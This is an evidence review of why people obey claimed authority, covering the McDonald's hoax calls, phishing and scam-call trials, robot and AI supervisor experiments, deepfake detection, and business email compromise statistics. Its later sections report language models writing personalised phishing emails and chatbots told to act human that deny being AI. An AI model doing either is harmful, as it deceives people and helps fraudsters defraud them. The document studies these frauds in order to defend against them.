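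The expert witnesses agreed that people had complied because of a strong instinct to obey perceived authority, but that can't be the whole explanation, since others at the same restaurant spoke to the same man and refused. A cook talked to him for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. Much later, a maintenance worker and several other employees decided the call was a fraud, which ended it. By some accounts, Summers had also phoned her own manager, who had been asleep when the caller claimed to have her on another line.

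The cook's refusal kept him out of the crime but didn't stop it, because the caller asked for someone else. He refused without confronting the caller or calling the police, much like the participants who lied to Milgram's experimenter over the telephone. Under dual control, a second employee's refusal would at least block the payment, unless the first employee could find someone else to approve it.

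The fiancé went to prison. Summers entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. Prosecutors charged a Florida security guard with making the call, but a jury acquitted him. The young woman sued McDonald's and won about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. Summers won $100,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages for the distress the company had caused by failing to warn her. The appeals court reduced Summers's punitive damages and upheld the rest of the verdict.

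### Would a warning have helped?

The Kentucky Court of Appeals found enough evidence to conclude that McDonald's managers had known about the hoaxes and consciously decided not to warn restaurants. The company had trained staff to cooperate with the police but had not told employees that a man was exploiting this. McDonald's disputed this account in a statement published by ABC News, saying that its operations manual covered hoax calls and that it had given managers guidance on them several times before the incident, but the jury sided with the two women.

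News of the hoax was available before the Mount Washington call, though such coverage doesn't reach every assistant manager. Overlawyered's *Bizarre Hoaxes On Restaurants Trigger Lawsuits* (2004), a legal blog post, cites a *Wall Street Journal* article from ten days before the call and says that restaurants were already training staff to avoid being fooled.

The court also thought the evidence supported the view that proper training or warnings would have prevented further hoaxes. No experiment tested this, but it is plausible. A manager who has heard that a man is calling restaurants, posing as a police officer and asking managers to search employees, can recognise the next call within a minute. The warning would make her doubt the caller's identity, even if she remained just as willing to obey a real officer. Telling her that most people obey authority would probably help much less, judging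 by the adults who heard Milgram's 65% figure and didn't revise their expectations of themselves.

### The calls that nobody counted

We can't tell how often managers obeyed from the thirty or more successes at McDonald's. According to Overlawyered's *strip search hoax*, the caller would try dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him. A manager who hung up had little reason to tell the police, so most failed calls probably left no record. Thirty successes would mean that one manager in ten complied if he made 300 calls, but only one in a hundred if he made 3,000. Hofling's 21 of 22 is a real compliance rate, though only for one situation, because the researchers also recorded the refusal.

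Even a very low rate is good enough for a patient criminal. If each call has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred calls is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The restaurant calls are therefore strong evidence that a voice and a claimed role can be enough to make some people do terrible things, but weak evidence that most people would. They also don't show that managers obeyed despite doubts about the caller. Summers seems to have believed the caller was a police officer, so her case supports the compliance reading mainly by showing how little it can take to convince someone of a false identity.

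### Who refused, and who was nearby

In several of the restaurant and shop cases, the call ended when someone new got involved. In 1999, a colleague at an Idaho pizza parlour walked in and confronted the caller, and in 2003 a search at a Florida grocery store stopped when another manager came in to fetch some keys. The caller had led the manager on the phone through a series of small steps, each a little worse than the last, much as the switches in Milgram's experiment rose by 15 volts at a time. Newcomers had not gone through those steps, so they saw at once how far things had gone.

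But having colleagues nearby didn't guarantee a refusal. Another assistant manager at Mount Washington saw the young woman in the office, gave her an apron to cover herself and returned to work. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 simulation in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order. Team members could speak to one another throughout, but 24 of the teams followed the order. They did so more often when members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. These are only associations, but they suggest that it matters whether colleagues feel able to object, as well as whether they are present. The teams also faced the doctor in person, unlike Rank and Jacobson's nurses.

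The young woman at Mount Washington had even less chance to question the order than the managers did. The court pointed out that she faced the real authority of her supervisors as well as the false authority of the police. Under Kentucky law, people in her position don't have to investigate. In a 1949 case the judges cited, a railway inspector claiming to be a detective ordered a man on a golf course into a car, and the court held that the man didn't have to ask whether the inspector was acting within his authority.

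Checking with her manager, Summers, wouldn't have helped her either, because Summers sincerely believed the police had ordered the search. A finance clerk faces the same problem when a fraudster has already deceived her manager. If she calls the manager back on a trusted number, the manager will honestly confirm the instruction. To expose the fraud, someone has to contact the executive who supposedly gave the original order.

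## Do claims of authority make phishing messages and scam calls work better?

In Bickman's experiment, the guard got far more people to give away a dime than the civilian did. Researchers have made similar comparisons with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to open a link or reveal information. They put an authority cue in only some emails and see which emails fool more people. Authority was the most effective tactic in some trials but the least effective in at least one.

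Many of these trials take their tactics from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence. Besides deferring to authority, people tend to return favours, stick to earlier commitments, go along with people they like, copy what others do (social proof) and want things that are running out (scarcity). If the authority principle holds for email, more people should comply with a request from the chief executive than with the same request from someone junior.

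### Authority in the inbox

In *Breaching the Human Firewall* (2015), Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues showed 121 students at an Australian university 12 emails and asked whether it was safe to click on the link in each. Four emails were genuine, four were generic phishing and four were spear phishing, which is tailored to the recipient. Within each type, one email used authority, one used scarcity, one used social proof and one used no tactic. The authority emails seemed to come from someone like a chief executive and had a more commanding tone.

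The students rated the links in the authority emails the safest. On a five-point scale, they rated them 0.32 points safer than links in scarcity emails and 0.33 points safer than links in social proof emails. The difference between authority emails and emails with no tactic was 0.20 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.42). Among the generic phishing emails, the students rated the one with no tactic safest. Butavicius and colleagues suggest that people may find pressure suspicious when the sender shows no inside knowledge.

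The spear-phishing results are more worrying. These emails differed from genuine ones only in the link's address, and the researchers had told the students how to check it. The students still judged 71% of the spear-phishing links safe, compared with 77% of the genuine ones. Their score for telling the two apart, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, was 0.67 with social proof, 0.59 with no tactic and 0.50 with authority. Perhaps they checked the address less carefully when the sender seemed important. But the study used only one email for each combination of tactic and email type, so some other feature of those emails could also explain the gap.

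Employees also seem to click more when an email carries an authority cue. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, analysed past results for nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 staff at a large British public-sector organisation. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which summarises earlier phishing trials, reports that both authority and urgency raised click rates, and that authority had the stronger effect. This finding is less certain than the number of staff suggests, because nine emails are very few for separating the effects of two cues, especially as the emails probably also differed in topic and layout.

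Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, sent phishing messages to more than 2,600 people and got nearly the opposite result. According to Butavicius and colleagues, authority was the least effective technique in the trial. People were more vulnerable to messages that gave them a strong sense of choosing for themselves, which an order would probably not do. Milgram's bluntest prod, which told participants they had no choice, similarly failed.

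Two more results suggest that authority works less well than some other tactics. *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* cites a 2020 study by De Bona and Paci in which urgency drew more responses than authority. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) reports that people find emails based on authority or scarcity more suspicious than emails that appeal to liking.

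### Why the trials disagree

Some of the conflict arises because studies compare authority with different things. Authority can be the least effective of several tactics and still do better than a plain email, or it can be the most effective and add little or nothing. Butavicius and colleagues found roughly the latter. Few of these results compare authority with a plain request, which is the comparison a fraudster needs when deciding whether to pose as a chief executive.

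The difference between measuring clicks and asking for opinions explains less about why the studies disagree than one might expect. Butavicius and colleagues asked students for judgements in a laboratory, whereas Wright and colleagues sent messages to people's real inboxes. But authority did well in two other studies that sent real messages: the one of British employees and a 2015 trial by Halevi and colleagues, which Butavicius and colleagues cite.

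The supposed sender's power over the recipient may matter more. A boss can affect an employee's pay and prospects, while a student may not know who the university's chief information officer is. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes a field experiment in which 7,225 undergraduates each received one of eight phishing emails. The one that threatened their course registration drew clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight. Students apparently respond to an institution when it controls something they need, though this comparison can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the topic.

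Authority also tends to be mixed with other cues. Butavicius and colleagues changed the sender and the tone together, and a message from a supposed superior often includes a deadline. The names in their emails were fictitious, so no student received an instruction from someone they knew. Business email compromise usually uses a real executive's name, so a trial with invented officials could easily underestimate its effect. The trial could also overestimate the effect if employees who know the executive notice that the request is out of character.

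### Three thousand scam calls

The largest telephone trial is easier to interpret because most of its comparisons changed only one feature. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) called 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University in March 2017, using each of ten versions of a scam on 300 phones. The staff didn't know about the study. A recorded message announced something urgent and asked the listener to press 1. A second message asked for the last four digits of the listener's Social Security number, which identity thieves can use to commit fraud. The system recorded whether people entered digits, but not which ones, then told them about the experiment and asked whether the scam had convinced them.

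In seven versions the caller claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. In the other three the caller claimed to be from the "W-2 Administration", an invented university payroll office named after a tax form. The university's real human resources department had objected to the use of its name. Tu and colleagues counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered digits and didn't later say they were unconvinced.

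| Comparison | Possibly tricked | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| IRS or payroll office | 3 of 600 or 39 of 600 | Yes |
| Washington or toll-free number | 2 of 300 or 12 of 300 | Yes |
| Male or female synthetic voice | 2 of 300 or 10 of 300 | No |
| Synthetic or recorded human voice | 2 of 300 or 6 of 300 | No |
| No caller name or "W-2 Administration" | 21 of 300 or 31 of 300 | No |
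| Reward or threat | 19 of 600 or 23 of 600 | No |

The payroll calls tricked thirteen times as many people as these IRS calls. Part of that gap may come from the phone numbers, since the payroll calls had a local area code and these IRS calls had a Washington one. A fairer comparison uses two versions with the same voice settings and local area code. The payroll warning tricked 21 of 300 people (7%), and the IRS lawsuit call tricked 6 of 300 (2%). This 3.5-fold gap is much smaller than the thirteenfold one, but chance alone would rarely produce it.

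A false claim of authority probably works best when the supposed authority has an ordinary reason to call. If people simply obeyed the most powerful caller, we would expect the IRS calls to have worked better than the payroll calls, because the IRS can take people to court while a payroll office mostly processes forms. But when Tu and colleagues asked people why the IRS calls hadn't convinced them, most said that the IRS wouldn't call like this or that they already knew about such scams. The payroll message was less familiar as a scam and concerned the listener's next pay cheque.

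The counts at each step suggest where the payroll office gained its advantage:

| Caller | Pressed 1 | Entered digits, among those who pressed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IRS (2,100 phones) | 98 (4.7%) | 61 (62%) |
| Payroll office (900 phones) | 158 (17.6%) | 87 (55%) |

Far more people stayed on the line for the payroll office than for the IRS, but those who stayed were no more likely to enter digits. That fits the idea that sounding internal mainly makes people more likely to believe who the caller claims to be, and has less effect on whether they act once they believe it. But some people may have pressed 1 out of curiosity, and the few who stayed on for the IRS may have been unusually trusting, so the result doesn't prove this. The percentages of phones are all low partly because most calls went to voicemail.

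In a test by Tu and colleagues, 10.3% of people were tricked when the caller ID displayed the name "W-2 Administration", compared with 7% when it didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 8 percentage points, so the result doesn't support the claim in their abstract that a spoofed caller ID was the key factor in tricking people. Caller names may well help scammers, and a larger trial could show that they do.

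The comparison between a synthetic and a human voice is also inconclusive. The synthetic voice had 2 successes and the human voice had 6, so few that a human voice could plausibly make no difference or triple the success rate. Every listener heard a stranger, so the trial didn't test voices that sound like someone the listener knows.

### People who complied and said they had doubts

Of the 148 people who entered digits, only 72 later answered whether the scam had convinced them, and 37 of those, about half, said it hadn't. Taken at face value, these 37 are the people that *d* stands for in the equation for acting despite doubt.

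The answers may be unreliable, because people heard the question just after learning that they had responded to a fake scam, when few would want to admit they had believed it. A few also said they had entered false digits, which is closer to playing along than to complying. Two people who heard the payroll calls said that a real payroll office would have asked for the whole number, but they still entered digits. The trial is decent evidence that some people go along with a request they doubt, but we can't use it to estimate how many, because it doesn't include the people who had doubts and hung up.

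### What AI adds to a phishing email

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). An adapted spam email got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails with some human help. Each group had only about 25 people, so the confidence interval around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 72%. Participants were also expecting targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click.

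We can't tell from those results what authority contributed. The human experts posed as an esteemed researcher from a top university, but they also used scarcity and offered a collaboration that would suit the recipients. The AI tool searched the web for each person's interests and colleagues, and its instructions included Cialdini's principles. The spam email differed from the others in nearly all of these ways.

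In a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of AI writing and personalisation separately. They tested phishing emails on 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. The click rate for generic emails was 3.9%, and it made little difference whether a person or an AI model had written them. The rate was 10.0% when AI models personalised the emails with information from the web, and 24.2% when people personalised them by hand.

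The gain therefore came from personalisation, and fluent AI writing added little by itself. Czybik and colleagues cite a university trial with 9,129 recipients, which also found that AI could match human writers when the emails seemed to come from inside the institution. Their own trial let AI models choose the supposed senders, so it doesn't isolate the effect of authority either.

The two trials reached different conclusions about whether AI can match people at spear phishing. One likely reason is that Heiding's experts wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the people in the later trial tailored each message. Czybik and colleagues also ran open models on their own computers and made little effort to optimise them. They regard their result as a lower bound, and today's stronger models would probably do better.

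Even at a 10% click rate, AI lets criminals afford to tailor phishing emails to many more people. Personalising an email cost about $0.03, so 10,000 of them would cost $300. At the rates in the trial, they would get 1,000 clicks, compared with 390 without personalisation, so each extra click would cost about 49 cents. A person writing by hand would get more clicks per email, but could hardly research 10,000 people one by one.

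In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which personal details matter. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs, had an AI model write phishing emails for each of them and asked what they would do with each email. The workers, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails that mentioned only their workplace and 43.0% of those that could also draw on their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project.

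The apparent sender also seemed to matter. Workers said they would click on 31.0% of emails from a department, 35.1% from a named person and 47.3% from a named person who mentioned the worker's real coworker. All 300 emails in the last group came from the most detailed level, so their other details could also explain the higher rate. But the published totals imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58 emails at that level. A coworker's name may therefore help more than the other details, although the AI model chose which emails would include it, and those emails may have been better in other ways.

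A familiar coworker isn't necessarily a superior, so this looks more like trust in a colleague than deference to rank. When the workers explained their ratings, 58% of their comments about the sender gave a reason for suspicion. Some found a title such as "safety compliance officer" convincing, while others distrusted senders they had never dealt with. The workers weren't deciding about real emails, so their answers are better evidence of what seems believable than of how many people would click.

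### Nobody has properly tested a cloned boss

No published randomised trial appears to compare a clone of a superior's voice with an unfamiliar voice giving the same order. This is a serious gap, because such a trial would directly measure how much a cloned voice increases compliance beyond an executive's name alone.

The most relevant study of cloned voices is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which simulated scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. The calls used a cloned familiar voice and seemed to come from a trusted number. The researchers conclude from their interviews that this combination is highly persuasive, particularly in a supposed family emergency. But the study reports no comparison voice, so it can't separate the effects of the voice, the number and the emergency. A call from a relative in trouble also appeals to affection more than to authority.

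Tu and colleagues mention an older experiment in which women, using their own voices, phoned 50 of their coworkers and tried to get their online banking usernames and passwords. Of those called, 32% handed them over. A perfect voice clone might do about as well if it could also hold the conversation. But no strangers made the same calls, so it is unclear how much the familiar voices helped.

A useful trial would need three groups of employees who all hear the same order. One group would hear it from a clone of their manager's voice, one from a stranger claiming to be the manager, and one from a stranger claiming to be a colleague of equal rank. If 10% obeyed the stranger posing as the manager and 15% obeyed the clone, the trial would need about 690 employees in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

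Such a trial would be hard to arrange. Tu and colleagues had to pause their calls for about 12 hours while an ethics board reviewed complaints, even though they had impersonated only a tax agency and a fictitious office. Cloning real managers' voices to deceive their staff would raise stronger objections, though a company could include it in security training if the managers agreed.

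## Do people obey machines, and can they recognise a synthetic voice or face?

There is no trial of a cloned manager, so the evidence on synthetic authority comes from experiments that each test half of the problem. In some, robots and chatbots gave instructions to people who knew they were dealing with a machine. Others tested whether people can tell synthetic voices and faces from real ones, which bears on *a*, the chance that a target accepts a false identity.

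### Orders from a robot

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports a shortened version of Milgram's procedure in which 20 people took orders from a robot experimenter and 20 from a professor. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*.

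The identical percentages don't show that a robot has as much authority as a professor, because the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −21 to +21 percentage points. The experiment also stopped at 150 volts, so it couldn't detect differences that might appear at higher voltages. In Milgram's first experiment nobody stopped before 300 volts, so a version that ended at 150 would have recorded 100% obedience. The robot experiment does show that most people will begin to hurt someone on a robot's instructions, since even the low end of the confidence interval for the robot group is about 70%. The participants may have been deferring to the university that put the robot in charge, much as one of Milgram's participants deferred to Yale.

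Robots get less obedience than humans when the task is boring. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) had people change file extensions while supervised by either a human or the humanoid robot Pepper. The supervisor urged them on whenever they seemed reluctant, for instance after a pause of more than ten seconds. Obedience was 63% with the robot and 75% with the human. A trial would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, so the shock experiment was probably too small to detect it.

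People changed an average of 224 files for the robot and 355 for the human, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work. The university also gives average times per file of 82 seconds for the robot and 23 for the human, but these can't be typical, because 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few people who had nearly stopped working probably raised the average. The file counts are more reliable, and they suggest that people did 37% less work for the robot.

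Roboticists at the University of Manitoba had earlier used the same kind of task and found a wider gap, with 46% obeying a small robot and 86% obeying a human. In their World Economic Forum article, *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), they say they had told participants they could leave at any time. Many raised this while arguing with the robot and then carried on. Some said afterwards they thought the robot might be broken. Like Milgram's doubters, they obeyed despite their suspicions, which weren't about who was giving the orders.

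A robot's role also seems to matter. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes an experiment in which Pepper persuaded people less as an authority figure than as a helpful peer. Norwegian SciTech News' *Robots improved student motivation and helped them perform better* (2026) describes a recent Norwegian pilot in which Pepper, working as a teaching assistant, got people to put extra effort into a difficult task. When people work slowly under a robot boss, its role may therefore matter more than the fact that it is a robot.

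People deferred far more readily to a robot that seemed to know the way out of a burning building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead volunteers to a conference room. It sometimes went to the wrong room first and drove around in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just seen it make mistakes.

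The researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure. If so, its authority was theoretical, meaning that people trusted it to know where the exit was. Following it may also have been a reasonable guess, since an emergency robot might well know about a nearer exit. The experiment did not compare the robot with a human guide or an ordinary sign. In smaller follow-up tests, people questioned the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, though some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

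### When the rule or the order comes from software

The largest direct comparison of human and AI authority used a rule with no purpose. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost participants $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. About half read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others read that another user of the survey site had.

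Compliance was 64.3% with ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% with the human's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so this result, unlike the one from the shock experiment, rules out a large difference. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the human's rule more often. Participants did feel closer to a fellow user (5.7 on an 11-point scale) than to ChatGPT (3.9).

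However, the experiment compared ChatGPT with a stranger on a survey site, neither of whom had any right to give orders, and participants read the rule in the researchers' own instructions. It is good evidence that many people follow a rule because it is a rule, but much weaker evidence that they see ChatGPT as an authority. The habit of following rules could help a fraudster who presents a payment request as company procedure, but it could equally help a company whose procedure is to call back before paying.

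People seem less willing to follow AI bosses than human ones. In four experiments with 1,701 people, *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* (2023) found that participants were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found a similar gap for advice to behave well. People worried less about how an AI would judge them, and they followed its advice more when it seemed more human.

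This fits the idea that people obey partly to avoid a confrontation, since someone who refuses a chatbot doesn't have to face a disappointed boss later. It also suggests why a criminal would hide that instructions come from an AI. People are less influenced by a known AI than by a human boss, at least when they dislike the instructions, but an AI that passes for the boss should have the boss's full influence.

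### Telling a fake from a person

On average, people who try to spot deepfakes do only slightly better than a coin toss. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these figures for accuracy, where guessing would score 50%:

| Material | Average accuracy | 95% interval | Results combined |
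|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Diel and colleagues describe this as chance performance because every interval includes 50%, but the audio interval is too wide to give a good estimate of how well people do. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found almost the same average, 56.1%, across 36 studies of still faces, but concluded that people do beat chance. The disagreement hardly matters to a company, because a check that is right 56% of the time is too unreliable for approving payments.

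Results also depend heavily on the question listeners are asked, which the averages don't show. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a cheap commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely said this about two real people with similar voices, so they weren't simply answering "same" to every pair.

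Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to decide whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and took the rest for real. The two tasks aren't strictly comparable, since a listener can recognise the boss's voice in a clone and still find it artificial. But a clerk answering the phone is much more likely to wonder who is calling than whether the caller is a person.

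Barrington's listeners had never met the speakers, and familiarity with the person can affect detection, according to *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies. But those listeners heard both clips back to back, while a clerk has to compare the call with her memory of the voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that some clones sounded more real to listeners than the people they copied.

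The lowest score comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?*, the study of scam scripts, in which 22 people judged 16 short clips and got 37.5% right. The researchers call this worse than chance, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, and picking at random among the three options would have scored 33%. A separate measure of how well participants could tell the voices apart was near zero, so they were probably guessing. The clips used stock voices that did not imitate anyone in particular.

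Many of these participants took hesitations and filler words as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same "uh"s and "um"s into both the human and AI versions. Participants who had attended cybersecurity training misjudged 9.6 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. For five of the eight human recordings, the most common answer was "AI", which suggests that an employee who judged callers by their voices would also suspect many genuine ones.

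### Why test scores overstate vigilance at work

A detection test tells people that some of the clips are fake, and Barrington and colleagues made half of them fake. A clerk gets no such warning, and almost all of her calls are genuine. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is a clone and that she listens to every call as carefully as the participants did. She would wrongly flag 32.6% of the real voices, as they did. In 1,000 calls, she would then flag:

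Clones: 1 × 0.608 ≈ 0.6

Real callers: 999 × 0.326 ≈ 326

Only about one in 540 of her suspicions would be correct. Nobody could keep a job while accusing a third of all callers of being robots, so she would have to become much slower to object. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, gives a rough estimate of the share of clones she would still catch. It assumes that how fake the voices sound to her follows two overlapping bell curves, one for real voices and one, centred slightly higher, for clones. If a listener with this level of skill raised her threshold until she challenged only 1% of real callers, she would catch about 5% of the clones. Even that estimate assumes she is listening for fakes, but her attention is probably on the payment.

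Training might help, but probably not enough. Measures such as practice with feedback and AI assistance raised average accuracy to 65% in the studies that Diel and colleagues combined. The 2026 study *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices without making their judgements more accurate.

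### A week of chatting with an AI

One experiment measured what people do when nobody has told them to look for an AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend someone for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. They asked volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each, supposedly for research on how people form relationships online. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent that made typos, paused before replying and went offline at night. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

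Some participants briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. When it forgot a name or introduced itself twice, an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough to reassure them. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once we know it. That may explain why the signs seemed clear afterwards, but not how participants chose correctly, because the researchers hadn't said which partner was the AI. Guessing would almost never produce 20 correct answers out of 22. The participants apparently already had the evidence they needed but made little use of it until they were asked which partner was the AI.

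Asking a caller whether they are an AI doesn't reliably reveal it. Gressel and colleagues instructed three commercial models to act human, and none admitted to being AI when asked in various ways. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of text and voice systems. Many admitted to being AI under ordinary conditions, but far fewer did when playing a character, and instructing them to hide it could almost eliminate these admissions.

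On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) installed the AI's app and about four (18%) installed the human's. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many people installed only one app. If six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If seven installed only the AI's app and one installed only the human's, the figure would be 7%. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app regardless of who recommended it.

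The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not professional scammers, and they chatted as part of their regular work. Participants seem to have preferred talking to the AI. They sent it most of their messages and rated it higher on emotional trust, and one called it "a very good listener".

The AI in the romance study had no authority over participants. It posed as a freelance software engineer or a social media consultant and asked for a favour after a week of sympathetic conversation, which is closer to Cialdini's principle of liking than to authority. A fake chief executive who phones an employee has only a few minutes and relies on the employee's existing relationship with the real one. The study is therefore a better guide to slower frauds, such as one where a supposed contact at a supplier chats with an accounts clerk for weeks before mentioning new bank details.

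Real scam compounds divide the work in a similar way. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and found that low-level workers, many of them trafficked, handled the friendly conversation before senior staff took over to extract the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI that ran the whole scam, and the bosses still had people make the request for money.

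## How much impersonation fraud depends on authority, and how much on AI?

Fraud statistics show fairly clearly that in most business email compromise (BEC), criminals pose as someone other than a chief executive, so a better imitation of one would not help them. The statistics are a much weaker guide to how much money AI helps criminals steal, because the count of AI cases depends on what victims notice and report.

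### The main forms of BEC

The clerk who sent $120,000 on a fake chief executive's orders fell for the type of BEC that most clearly relies on rank. Criminals probably pose as chief executives and finance chiefs because staff are less likely to challenge their instructions, according to *Manufacturing and Construction Top Targets for Business Email Compromise* (2019), an analysis by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

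Supplier fraud, in which staff pay a false invoice or send a real payment to a new account, needs no order from anyone senior. Police arrested a man in Lithuania on suspicion of using false invoices to get at least $100 million from multinational companies.

Criminals who hijack a mailbox can read the correspondence, wait until a payment is due and reply in the existing thread. Their email comes from a genuine address, and they can copy the owner's writing style. A clerk may already be so likely to accept such an email that a deepfake could add little to the criminals' chance of success.

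In payroll diversion, the criminal poses as an ordinary employee and asks human resources to send the salary to a new account. In a property sale, the criminal poses as the lawyer or agent and sends the buyer false instructions for the final payment. FinCEN's *Business Email Compromise in the Real Estate Sector*, which covers 2020 and 2021, describes criminals breaking into networks to get confidential information for such frauds. The FBI gives the example of a criminal who posed as a title company, the firm that handles the closing, and told an elderly buyer in Missouri to wire more than $1.3 million. The buyer may have deferred to the company's expertise, but already intended to pay someone. The FBI counts such home buyers as BEC victims, so its BEC total includes money lost by individuals rather than businesses.

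### How often criminals pose as the boss

For its 2019 analysis, FinCEN took random samples of banks' reports of suspected business email compromise, including failed attempts. Criminals posed as a chief executive or another senior officer in 33% of the 2017 incidents but only 12% of the 2018 ones. The share involving fraudulent invoices rose from 30% to 39%. Banks filed about 11,000 reports in 2017 and nearly 14,000 in 2018, so the number involving fake executives fell from roughly 3,600 to 1,700. FinCEN thought businesses had probably become more aware of the trick. It also began counting impersonations of outsiders, mostly estate agents, in 2018, and the new category may have changed how analysts sorted some incidents.

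Fake executives also asked for less money, averaging $50,373 per transaction, compared with $125,439 for criminals posing as suppliers or clients. Invoice fraud made up 30% of the incidents and 41% of the money, so these averages imply that fake executives accounted for only about 18% of the money. A large bill from a supplier may look more normal than an executive's request for a large secret transfer.

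In a more recent American survey of corporate finance staff by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), 49% of respondents reported fraudsters posing as senior executives to get a transfer in 2024, down 8 percentage points from a year earlier. Fake vendors (60%) and other fake third parties (63%) were more common. One company can meet all three, so these percentages don't measure each type's share of business email compromise (BEC). Members' examples in AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) mostly involve familiar processes and small failures of verification, and the report describes deepfake impersonation as only "beginning to emerge".

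UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, publishes a better series in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which counts only cases in which the victim lost money. "CEO scams" fell from 461 cases in 2021 to 197 in 2025, and losses fell from a peak of £13.4 million in 2022 to £5.6 million in 2025. Invoice and mandate scams, in which the victim sends a real payment to the wrong account, cost £41.3 million in 2025. Many of those victims were private customers paying builders or solicitors. On business accounts alone, there were 171 CEO scams costing £4.8 million and 1,217 invoice scams costing £28.0 million.

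| Data | What the percentages describe | Fake executive | Fake supplier or invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN, 2017 | Sampled bank reports, including attempts | 33% | 30% |
| FinCEN, 2018 | Sampled bank reports, including attempts | 12% | 39% |
| AFP, 2024 | Respondents who reported each type | 49% | 60% |
| UK Finance, 2025 | Business cases of these two types only | 12% | 88% |

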